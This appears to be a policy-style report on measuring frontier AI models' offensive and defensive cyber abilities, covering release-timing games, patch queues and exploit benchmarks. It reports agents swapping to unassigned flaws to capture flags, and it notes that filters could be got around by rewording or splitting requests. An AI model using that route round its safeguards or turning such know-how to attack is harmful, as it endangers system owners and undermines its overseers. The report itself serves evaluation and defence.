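*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds chance and a release decision to this kind of race. It describes the race as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. An AI laboratory moves first by deciding when each side gets its new model. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds, each taking one action per round.

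The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, and can then use the exploit every week. The defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can take a shortcut by working back from it to an exploit. Owners install the patch at a steady 11% of machines per week, so full coverage takes about nine weeks. The researchers derived this pace from the security company Edgescan's average of about 63 days for fixing flaws in the software sector. Each week's attack does damage in proportion to the share of machines still unpatched.

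Five numbers describe what an AI model can do in this game. Each is the probability that an attempt at a step succeeds in one round, which represents a week. Both sides share the rate for finding flaws, attackers use the rates for building exploits and for working back from patches, and defenders use the rates for writing and testing patches. Shipping always succeeds and takes one round. A step with probability κ takes 1/κ rounds on average, so the average time for several steps is the sum of these terms. An attacker using Claude Mythos Preview needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds on average, to find a flaw and build an exploit. The last two columns of the table give these sums for each model, leaving out the attacker's shortcut of working back from patches.

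| AI model | Find flaw | Build exploit | Work back from patch | Write patch | Test patch | Mean rounds to exploit | Mean rounds to shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
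| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Landolt and colleagues say that the attacker has an exploit before the defender ships a patch because the defender has more steps to complete. By their rates, this happens only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. When both sides use GPT-4o or o4-mini, the defender ships first on average. The attacker is always ahead if the comparison runs until the patch is fully installed, nine rounds after it ships. Because having fewer steps is not enough to put the attacker ahead of the patch, evaluators have to measure how fast each step goes.

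The main result is that the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker, but gains almost nothing when both improve together. The researchers measure the benefit as defender welfare, which is the damage from attacks, counted as a negative number, minus a small penalty for the defender's work. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22, and the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker only Opus 4.6, welfare improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. In the worked example, too, the gap shrinks by 2 days when both sides have the model and by 9.5 when only defenders do.

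The laboratory can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers. Early access for defenders was the best option in 80% to 95% of simulated cases, depending on which pair of successive models the researchers compared. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 rounds (about 168 days) with two flaws and 12 rounds with one. Both lengths depend on what each week of delay costs the laboratory. The researchers had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values and chose one for the main result.

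### How far to trust the game

Both players can see everything in this game, so the defender knows how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which real defenders seldom know. Landolt and colleagues concede that this overstates the defender's strength, but they argue that the case for early access still holds because the protection comes from the difference in ability. Seeing the attacker's progress mainly helps a defender choose which flaw to fix first, and early access also came out best when there was only one flaw to fix, so their argument is plausible, though the size of the benefit is less certain.

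The game is also zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The researchers regard this as an upper limit on harm, since a real attacker has costs and would attack less. The limit holds for one attacker who takes one action a week, but cheaper attacks may tempt people who would not have tried before, and a single attacker can run many agents at once. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker's code was running on a victim's system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations.

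The five rates are the weakest part, because nobody measured them. Landolt and his co-authors gave benchmark results and developers' own reports to five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asked each to estimate the rates. All five were the same language model, GPT-5.1, with different instructions, so their disagreements probably understate the real uncertainty. The figure of 80% to 95% reflects only those disagreements. The simulated experts also had to convert the share of tasks a model solves into a chance of success per week, though that share includes no information about time.

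At least one of the estimates looks far too low. A rate of 0.29 means that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 24 days on average to turn a patch into an exploit, but the researchers write in their introduction that this work has gone from taking days or weeks to taking hours. The game couldn't represent a time that short anyway, because each round lasts a week.

An admissibility test could replace the estimates with measurements, and results from the game partly show which rates most need precision. When the researchers varied the rates, patch testing and patch writing had the greatest influence on attack success and defender welfare, and exploit building had the most influence among the attacker's abilities. The rate for working back from patches mattered least, but that finding deserves little weight if the rate is wrong. The researchers also assume that attackers can't steal the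 new model or get an equally good one elsewhere during the head start. They leave competition between laboratories to future work, although a rival's release could quickly end the defenders' advantage.

### What average times hide

In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender who has failed to write a patch for 20 weeks is as likely to succeed next week as one who has just started. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,400 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. They found that patching times have a heavy tail, meaning very long delays are much more common than they would be if the chance of success were constant, as it is in the game.

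The average time to fix a flaw is a poor summary when a few flaws take much longer than the rest. Suppose a vendor fixes nine flaws in 5 days each and a tenth in 355 days. The average is 40 days, the same as the defender's total in the worked example. But against an attacker who needs 15 days, the first nine flaws cause no exposure, while the tenth stays open to attack for 340 days. A model that halved the time for the first nine would lower the average to 37.75 days without reducing exposure, while one that halved only the time for the tenth would cut exposure by more than half.

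Average times also don't show how often the attacker finishes before the defender. If the attacker takes 30 days on average and the defender 15, and each has a constant daily chance of finishing, the attacker finishes first about a third of the time. Evaluators can estimate that probability only if they keep the individual times.

Unfinished attempts also make speed harder to measure. Rodriguez and colleagues stopped each attempt after 30 commands, so a failed attempt has no completion time. If evaluators average only the successes, a model that solves the three easiest tasks quickly and fails the rest may look faster than one that solves them all. Evaluators should therefore report the share of tasks finished by given times, such as one hour, one day and one week, along with the median and the slowest cases.

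### Why equal speed-up can mean more exploits

Loop time is measured for one flaw, but vendors have to deal with many at once. Yun and colleagues treat unpatched flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it. Defenders can patch only a limited number in a given time, while attackers succeed more often as the queue grows because they have more flaws to choose from.

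In an illustration with invented parameters, the researchers compared three cases.

| Case | New flaws per unit of time | Patching capacity | Exploits per unit of time | Exploits as a share of new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| Both sides four times faster | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 41% |
| Attackers alone four times faster | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 66% |

When both sides become four times faster, everything that used to happen in four months happens in one, and the typical length of the queue doesn't change. Each flaw is as likely as before to end in an exploit, but four times as many flaws pass through each month, so organisations suffer four times as many exploits a month. If only attackers speed up, the queue also grows, and exploits rise more than sixfold.

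The fourfold rise depends on Yun and colleagues' assumption that new flaws also arrive four times as fast. That makes sense if AI uncovers a large stock of old flaws, or if programmers use it to write more faulty code. If the number of new flaws stayed at 5 while patching capacity rose to 10, defenders could keep the queue short and exploits would fall well below 2.06. Evaluators therefore need to know how many additional flaws a model uncovers, as well as how fast attackers exploit each flaw and defenders patch it.

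The figures are only illustrative. In a steady state, as many flaws must leave the queue as join it, but 2.5 patches and 2.06 exploits total 4.56, against 5 arrivals. The researchers checked a more general version of their queue against the open-source data, and it closely reproduced the number of open flaws. But those data record when people reported and fixed flaws, not when attackers exploited them, so they can't confirm the exploit counts.

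Speeding up attack and defence equally can do harm even if flaws don't become more common. Cosandal and colleagues hold the arrival rate of flaws constant and assume that each attacker working on a flaw attracts others. In their example, the attackers on a flaw multiply at a rate of 0.4 and leave at a rate of 0.25 after using it, so their number grows at a rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25. They can patch at a rate of 1 while new flaws arrive at 0.8, which leaves spare patching capacity of 0.2. The discovery rate and the spare capacity both exceed the attackers' growth rate, and the average flaw is exploited 34 times before it is patched.

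The researchers then doubled the abilities of both sides. The attackers' growth rises to 0.8 − 0.25, or 0.55, because AI doesn't make them leave any sooner. Spare patching capacity rises to 2 − 0.8, or 1.2, but discovery only doubles to 0.5. The defenders' bottleneck is now discovery instead of patching, and discovery is slower than the growth in attackers, so the expected number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. Most flaws are still exploited a limited number of times, but defenders occasionally overlook one for a long time, and the number of attackers grows faster with the delay than the probability of such a delay falls.

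No real flaw attracts unlimited attackers, and in a second version, where their interest fades, the expected number stays finite. But the bottleneck moves the same way whether or not that number is infinite. If an evaluator found that a model doubled patching capacity, the model would help the defenders in the original example, who were short of that capacity. Once they had the model, a further gain in patching would help them much less than a gain in finding flaws.

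## How is the finding of vulnerabilities tested?

Cyber attack and cyber defence can both start with the discovery of a flaw. Evaluators can test this step by asking a model to find a flaw that has already been published, a flaw they have planted in working code, or unknown flaws in current software.

Rediscovery of a known flaw is easy to mark because evaluators already have the vulnerable code, the patch and an input that triggers the flaw. Success proves that the model can trigger a real flaw, unless it remembers the answer from its training data. A planted flaw has no published answer, and evaluators know how many they planted, so they can count how many the model missed. But a planted flaw may be easier to spot than a programmer's honest mistake, and a model that remembers the original code might notice the altered lines. Finding an unknown flaw in current software is the best proof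 that a model could supply an attacker with a zero-day. But nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so when a search finds nothing, evaluators can't tell whether the model is weak or the code is sound.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can rediscover 1,507 old flaws in 188 open-source projects. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have all reported results on it. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs until they crash. In the main task, Level 1, the agent receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to write an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. Both versions contain sanitizers, checks that stop a program when it misuses memory, so a computer can mark the result.

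An agent that is given a description of a flaw is confirming what someone else found. Level 0 withholds the description, so it is a much closer test of discovery. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at Level 0 and about 9% at Level 1, where it was given the description.

Level 1 scores have risen fast. The best result in the 2025 paper was 22%, from GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported higher scores for models they sell. A summary page titled *CyberGym* lists Anthropic's figures as 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. In June 2026 OpenAI claimed 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Lushbinary's *GPT-5.5-Cyber vs Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

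OpenAI's lead amounts to about 27 tasks out of 1,507, which could be chance. Some of the remaining failures also come from faults in the test, such as descriptions that don't match the patch. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security vendor depthfirst, argues that even the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real ability. CyberGym therefore can no longer do much to distinguish a new frontier model from those already on sale. It also scores agents only on whether they succeed, not on how quickly, although Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

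### Searching without a description

A newer test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), omits the description. It gave agents 920 old versions of open-source programs, each with at least one known flaw. An agent had to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it within 90 minutes and a $10 budget. The last column of the table counts only agents that found and fixed the flaw the researchers had in mind.

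| Model | Triggered any flaw | Found and fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 26.2% |

Few of these agents failed at patching, so most of the gap between the columns comes from agents that found some other flaw. That flaw would be just as useful to an attacker. But the programs are old, so somebody may have since published that flaw too.

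A cap on spending can make a test badly understate what a well-funded attacker would achieve. Without the $10 limit, Opus 4.6 triggered a flaw in two-thirds of the programs instead of two-fifths. Shi and colleagues also varied the time limit and report diminishing returns. Gemini 3 Pro gained little after the first hour, but Opus 4.5, with no cost limit, completed the whole task in 13.9% of cases within 30 minutes, 23.2% within 60 and 34.1% within 90. It gained more in the last half hour than in the one before, so it would probably have completed more cases with more time.

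In Shi and colleagues' account of a typical successful run, the agent begins by reading a description of the vulnerability, which this task is supposed to withhold. If some agents did see a description, the scores overstate how well they search without one.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* directly tests the effect of hints. It contains 40 flaws in 25 systems, taken from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Agents attempt the detection task with no hint, with the general type of weakness, or with the type and a title. A model that succeeds only with the title is of limited use to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. Stanford's results table covers ten models and 24 test items but has results for only 28% of the combinations, which is too few to rank the models on detection. Even in a full table, each of the 40 flaws would account for 2.5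 percentage points of a model's score.

### Contamination

A developer may have trained a model on bug reports, patches and articles about a published flaw. To check for this contamination, researchers compare the model's success on flaws published before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

| Model and test | Solved, published before cutoff | Solved, published after cutoff |
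|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CyberGym | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1, CyberGym | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, CyberGym | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with no cost limit, CyberGym-E2E | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2, CyberGym-E2E | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and both research teams conclude that memory has little effect. That conclusion is convincing for the Claude models, whose scores hardly change, but less so for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, which both did about 40% worse on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1 solved eight of 142 newer tasks, and with so few successes, a real drop can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

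OpenAI built a new test for GPT-6 Astra because it was worried that the model might remember old flaws. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits. It scored 39% on a version made from flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer that tests only on old flaws should expect its scores to be too high.

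### How much testing is proportionate?

A better test usually costs more, and the principle of proportionality in EU law limits what a regulator may demand. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, February 2026) applies this principle to a scenario in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. It compares CyberGym and BountyBench with HonestCyberEval, a test with planted flaws.

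HonestCyberEval is cheap to run and gives the model the passages of code that contain the planted flaws. A model that can't find a flaw in those passages is unlikely to find one in half a million lines of code, so failing the test is much more informative than passing it. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which experts work and covers more steps of an attack, but evaluators have to set up several systems. CyberGym tests models on the most flaws, which makes its results the most statistically reliable, but it apparently costs the most. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and the other two only if there are signs of higher risk.

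Starting with a cheap screening test makes sense for small developers but would save frontier developers very little, since a full run of CyberGym cost Wang and colleagues only about $3,000 per model with extended reasoning switched off. The article also overstates what CyberGym tests when it credits it with "highly realistic evaluations of end-to-end discovery and exploitation", because the main task describes the flaw and ends at a crash. Two of the article's co-authors have an interest in the field. Vasilios Mavroudis helped create HonestCyberEval, and Dan Lahav holds equity in Irregular, which builds cyber evaluations.

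### FrontierCyber

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains why the company moved to testing on real systems. Models were solving so much of the older benchmarks that scores no longer showed the limits of the strongest models, and many of the remaining tests used flaws with public solutions. Hunting for zero-days in live software avoids both problems, but the result depends on the choice of target, the operator and luck, and nobody can repeat the hunt fairly once the flaw is public.

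In FrontierCyber, the model attacks a real phone, database, network or software service with its normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. It fixes the starting position, the tools, the budget and the goal, such as reading a protected file, and hides a code that the model can obtain only by reaching that goal. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is, so Irregular estimates the difficulty and revises the estimate after seeing what models achieve. It also gives credit for partial progress, such as finding a new flaw without completing the attack. An evaluator interested in how well models find flaws needs that credit reported separately.

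Real systems change, and a zero-day becomes an N-day once the vendor discloses it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. That makes it hard to track progress over time, but it suits a release decision, because evaluators can run the new model alongside the best one already on sale. Irregular says models have found previously unknown flaws in several systems, but its introduction to the benchmark gives no scores, and outsiders can't yet check how well the difficulty ratings work.

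### Searches of real software

Wang and colleagues also searched for unknown flaws in the current versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and GPT-5 produced 56. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, the researchers confirmed seven zero-days from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Counting crashes instead of confirmed zero-days would have more than doubled the apparent success of both models.

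Much larger numbers come from organisations that searched their own software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the organisation fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, including those 271, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the 271, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It usually bases a high rating on the kind of crash, because it doesn't normally build exploits to check. One high-severity flaw is seldom enough to take over the browser.

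Mozilla's harness made the model write and run a test case for each suspected flaw, which removed a lot of speculation. But Mozilla doesn't say how many reports its engineers rejected, so the share that were real is unknown. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, compared with 271 fixes with the newer model. The increase can't be attributed to the newer model alone, because Mozilla built its own harness in between and credits both. Evaluators could separate the two effects by running both models through the finished harness on the same code.

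The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Klarich (2026), in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity*, reports 26 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) covering 75 issues. The company usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month. That comparison overstates the models' contribution, because this was a first full scan of code that had accumulated over years, and Klarich attributes most, not all, of the findings to AI. The blog flyingpenguin also disputes the count. Klarich says the count excludes products from CyberArk, which Palo Alto Networks bought, but the blog traces three of the CVEs to a CyberArk product line.

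Klarich told Axios for *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) that about 30% of the models' reports were false, though the rate varied widely with the information the models received. Mozilla doesn't supply this figure. Palo Alto Networks (2026) also claims that three weeks of analysis with the models matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. An admissibility test needs this kind of comparison, but the claim needs an independent check because the company sells services based on these models.

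In Britain, teams from nine government organisations scanned their public code for a month. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. The average of about £32 per finding understates the cost of finding a new flaw, because the 407 include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had contained, and the £13,000 excludes staff costs.

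The Centre also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many models at or near the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. If a controlled test confirmed this, withholding the newest model would do little to slow attackers' search for flaws. At Mozilla, however, each better model found more flaws and demonstrated them more clearly, with the rest of the system in place.

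AISI spent two weeks searching a staging copy of its own cloud research platform, a separate version with no real users or data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* puts the total token bill at under £1,000. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. Reading source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were harmless or impossible to exploit. This method took the most human time because experienced engineers had to sort the reports.

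| Search | Result | Share of reports that were real | Token cost | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 271 flaws fixed | Not given | Not given | Makes the browser and had early access from Anthropic |
| Klarich | 75 issues in 26 CVEs | About 70% | Not given | His company makes the products and sells AI security services |
| Government Cyber Coordination Centre | 407 findings | Not given | £13,000 | Assesses its own pilot |
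| AISI | Several serious flaws, no total | Not given | Under £1,000 | Assesses its own platform |

### What a loop test should record

These searches establish that current models find real flaws in well-defended software, but not how much time they save. For that, evaluators need five measures, with and without the model:

- Time to first confirmed finding runs from the start of the search until a person or an automatic check confirms a real flaw.
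- Cost per confirmed finding is everything spent on the search, including staff and failed runs, divided by the number of confirmed flaws.
- Severity is the harm each flaw could do, on a scale that evaluators choose beforehand. People should assign it, since AISI's engineers found that models often exaggerate.
- Novelty is the share of confirmed flaws that neither the public nor the vendor knew about when the search began.
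- Expert review time is the hours that specialists spend on all reports, including false ones, divided by the number of confirmed flaws.

Suppose a model produces 100 reports, each takes two hours to review, and 30 describe real flaws. The review takes 200 hours, or 6.7 hours per real flaw. If 70 described real flaws, the same share as at Palo Alto Networks, the review would take 2.9 hours per real flaw.

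At invented prices of £30 in tokens per report and £60 an hour for a reviewer, the 100 reports cost £15,000, or £500 per real flaw. A defender in this position would gain much more from a more accurate model than from a cheaper one, because doubling the share of real reports to 60% would halve the cost per real flaw to £250, while free tokens would lower it only to £400.

### One flaw or all of them

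An attacker with the same 100 reports can stop at the first real flaw. If the reports are in random order, the attacker will check a little over three on average, which takes about 6.5 hours. The defender has to check all 100, which takes 200 hours, and then write 30 patches. Even if only three of the 30 real flaws were useful in an attack, the attacker would find one after about 50 hours on average. So at the same discovery rate, the attacker reaches the next step of the loop much sooner. The advantage is smaller against a target like Firefox, where attackers usually have to combine several flaws.

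Mozilla argues that making vulnerabilities easier to find will favour defenders in the end. Software contains a finite number of flaws, and attackers have long benefited from those that only skilled people could find, after months of work. If machines can find those too, defenders can fix them before attackers find them.

How well this works depends on how many flaws the defender misses. Suppose the defender has removed 90% of the flaws in a program. An attacker who independently found one flaw has a 10% chance that it still works. With five flaws, the chance that at least one still works is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and with ten it is 65%.

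An attacker is less likely to succeed if the defender uses the same model, because both will tend to find the same flaws. Different models' findings overlap less. In Wang and colleagues' hunt for zero-days, GPT-5 found three times as many as GPT-4.1 but missed three of the seven that GPT-4.1 found. Klarich likewise says that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tend to find different types of flaw. A defender who fixes everything one model finds can still be open to an attacker using another, so evaluators should record both how many flaws a new model finds and which of those existing models miss.

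## How is judgement about exploitability tested?

Many flaws are no use to an attacker. Some sit in code that no outsider can reach. Sometimes the owner has switched off the feature that contains the flaw, or other defences limit an attacker to crashing the program rather than taking control of it. Attackers also have limited time and need only one way in, so they ignore many flaws they could exploit. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of 23 studies, notes that research on exploitability starts from the problem that most detected flaws are hard to exploit, so fixing them all wastes effort.

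Developers often have to judge exploitability when a scanner warns them that their product uses a library with a published flaw. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) collected 75 such cases from open-source projects. Experts judged that the flaw affected the project in only 22 of them (29.3%). In 38 of the other cases, an attacker had no way to reach the faulty code. The share may differ elsewhere, because the cases come from popular projects whose developers had already reacted to the flaw.

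Each case took an expert about half an hour, so one person would need 100 hours for 200 warnings. Five experts who independently labelled the same 15 cases disagreed on some of them, with agreement of 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attackers need the same judgement, to avoid spending days on a flaw they cannot exploit. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that this shortage of expert time has protected smaller organisations, because skilled attackers save their effort for more valuable targets. Irregular also expects defenders' sorting of alerts to break down as attacks multiply, but gives no measurements of either effect.

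### ExploitGym

The most convincing way to show that a flaw is exploitable is to exploit it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 real flaws that developers had already patched. Of these, 520 come from 161 ordinary programs, mostly through the collection that CyberGym was built from. Another 185 come from public bug reports on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 from two public collections of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It therefore only had to turn a known flaw into an attack.

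Each target held a secret code, or flag, that an agent could read only by running its own commands with privileges it should not have. To succeed, the agent had to submit the flag and convince an AI judge that it had used the assigned flaw. Agents had two hours per flaw. The researchers first switched off the targets' standard defences, then repeated the successful attempts with those defences on.

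| Model | Flags captured | Successes (assigned flaw) | Alignment rate | Successes with defences on | Average minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% | 45 | 102 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 56.7% | 21 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% | 3 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% | 0 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 66.7% | 0 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 77.8% | 0 | 14 |
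| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% | 0 | 118 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 13%. The models differed most on the kernel, where GPT-5.5 succeeded 22 times, Mythos Preview 12 times, and no other model more than once. OpenAI has since reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which is comparable only if OpenAI used the same time limit and left the same defences off.

Exploitability depends on the system, so a judgement about it has to specify which defences are in place. With defences turned on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of the 157 cases where it had succeeded without them, and GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120.

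The time limit also held scores down. In a longer trial, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours and did not clearly level off before the six-hour limit. GPT-5.5's attempts cost $34.55 each on average, or about $259 per success counting failed attempts.

The comparison between the two leading models is slightly uneven. Anthropic helped to run Mythos Preview and gave it an extra file of instructions. Only a Claude-based judge marked its attempts, whereas other companies' models had a second judge based on GPT-5.5. On 58 attempts labelled by experts, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that used the wrong flaw, so Mythos Preview's total may be slightly too high.

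### Filters off and on

Wang and colleagues ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models under those companies' access programmes for approved researchers, which switch off the filters. They mention no such programme for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM-5.1, so safeguards may have lowered those two models' scores. The programmes also don't change how a model was trained to respond, so it may still refuse tasks. GPT-5.4 refused 36 on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

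When the researchers restored OpenAI's usual filters, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it issued any commands. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and was still examining the target when the filters stopped it.

That is a strong result against someone who openly asks for an exploit. But the researchers used their ordinary prompts and did not reword or split requests as a real attacker would. The filters would equally stop a defender asking whether a flaw in the company's own product was dangerous.

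### Alignment rates and early stops

The alignment rate in the table is the share of an agent's captured flags that it won through the assigned flaw. It ranged from 36.4% for GLM-5.1 to 83.1% for GPT-5.4. "Alignment" here does not refer to a model's values. The rate also does not measure how well a model judges exploitability, because an agent that captures one flag through the assigned flaw and fails every other task has a rate of 100%.

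GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags by exploiting a flaw other than the one it was assigned, and Mythos Preview captured 69 this way. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the assigned flaw was not exploitable and searched the program for a different one.

A defender who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is should count only successes. Flags are the better measure of the threat from attackers, who don't care which flaw gets them in. The choice of measure matters for a release decision. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Mythos Preview as much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and says that older tests hid the difference because both models scored close to the maximum. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was 31% ahead by successes and 8% ahead by flags.

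Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging the flaw not exploitable. Opus 4.7 had fewer than half as many successes as the older Opus 4.6, but it cost $3.40 per flaw against $21.76. Over the whole test, Opus 4.7 cost about $436 per success and Opus 4.6 about $1,303. An attacker with plenty of flaws to choose from might prefer the model that stops early, while a defender who trusted its judgements could leave dangerous flaws unpatched.

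ExploitGym can't show how many of these early stops were mistakes, because nobody knows whether each of the 898 flaws is exploitable. Agents exploited 239 of them across all the runs, including the longer ones, so a verdict of "not exploitable" on any of those 239 was wrong under the test's conditions. The other 659 may be impossible to exploit or merely too hard for these agents. An evaluator could ask a new model for its verdict on the 239 and count how many it wrongly calls unexploitable.

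### From patch to exploit

N-days need separate tests because the attacker has the patch, which ExploitGym withholds by default. The faster an attacker can turn the patch into an exploit, the less time system owners have to install the patch safely.

Xiao and colleagues timed how long AI models took to build exploits from 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. With its safeguards off, Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two. On 21 patches to the Windows kernel, where the agents had compiled programs instead of source code, Mythos Preview built eight exploits and the other models built none. These are Anthropic's tests of its own models, and each Firefox time is the fastest of three attempts. The Firefox exploits worked only against the engine on its own, and an attack on the full browser would have to get through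 further defences.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also withheld the source code, giving agents 100 pairs of compiled programs from before and after a patch. GPT-5.6 reproduced the flaw in 88 cases and built an exploit in 20, while Claude Opus 5 reproduced 85 and exploited six. On 20 of the tasks, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 both with and without the patched version. It built five exploits with the patched version and two without it, and the average cost was $31.42 with it and $36.59 without. Five successes are too few to estimate the size of the benefit reliably. But in 17 of the 26 successful runs in the main test, the patch pointed directly to the flaw that the agent exploited.

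*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) is the most realistic of these tests because it kept the phones' normal protections on and used a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers started with 10,301 published Linux flaws and used automatic filters and the model's judgement to pick out 152 that might affect Android phones. Their agents triggered 38 of these from an ordinary app and built exploits for 17. In trials on real Pixel phones, adapted versions of the exploits worked in 12 of 14 cases.

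| Test | Model | Exploits | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 of 18 | First in under 1 hour, all in about 12 | Up to 3 million tokens per attempt |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 | Crashes for 18 flaws within 6 hours | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 20 of 100 | 2.1 hours per task on average | $28 per task, or $141 per exploit |
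| Shehada and Qian | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 of 152 | Median of 14.3 agent-hours per exploit | Median of $321, or $1,692 with all failures and screening |

The cost per exploit in CyberBinGym is low partly because the targets were weakly protected. When the researchers rebuilt the 20 exploited programs with standard protections, GPT-5.6 exploited only two.

Shehada and Qian also measured how long public Linux fixes took to reach Pixel phones. The median was 181 days across the eight cases where a Pixel model received a fix during the study. An attacker who started when the fix became public and needed 14.3 hours would have had a working exploit for about 180 of those days. Later changes to the software gave little protection, since the agents adapted every exploit to a newer version of the same kernel branch for a median of $12.

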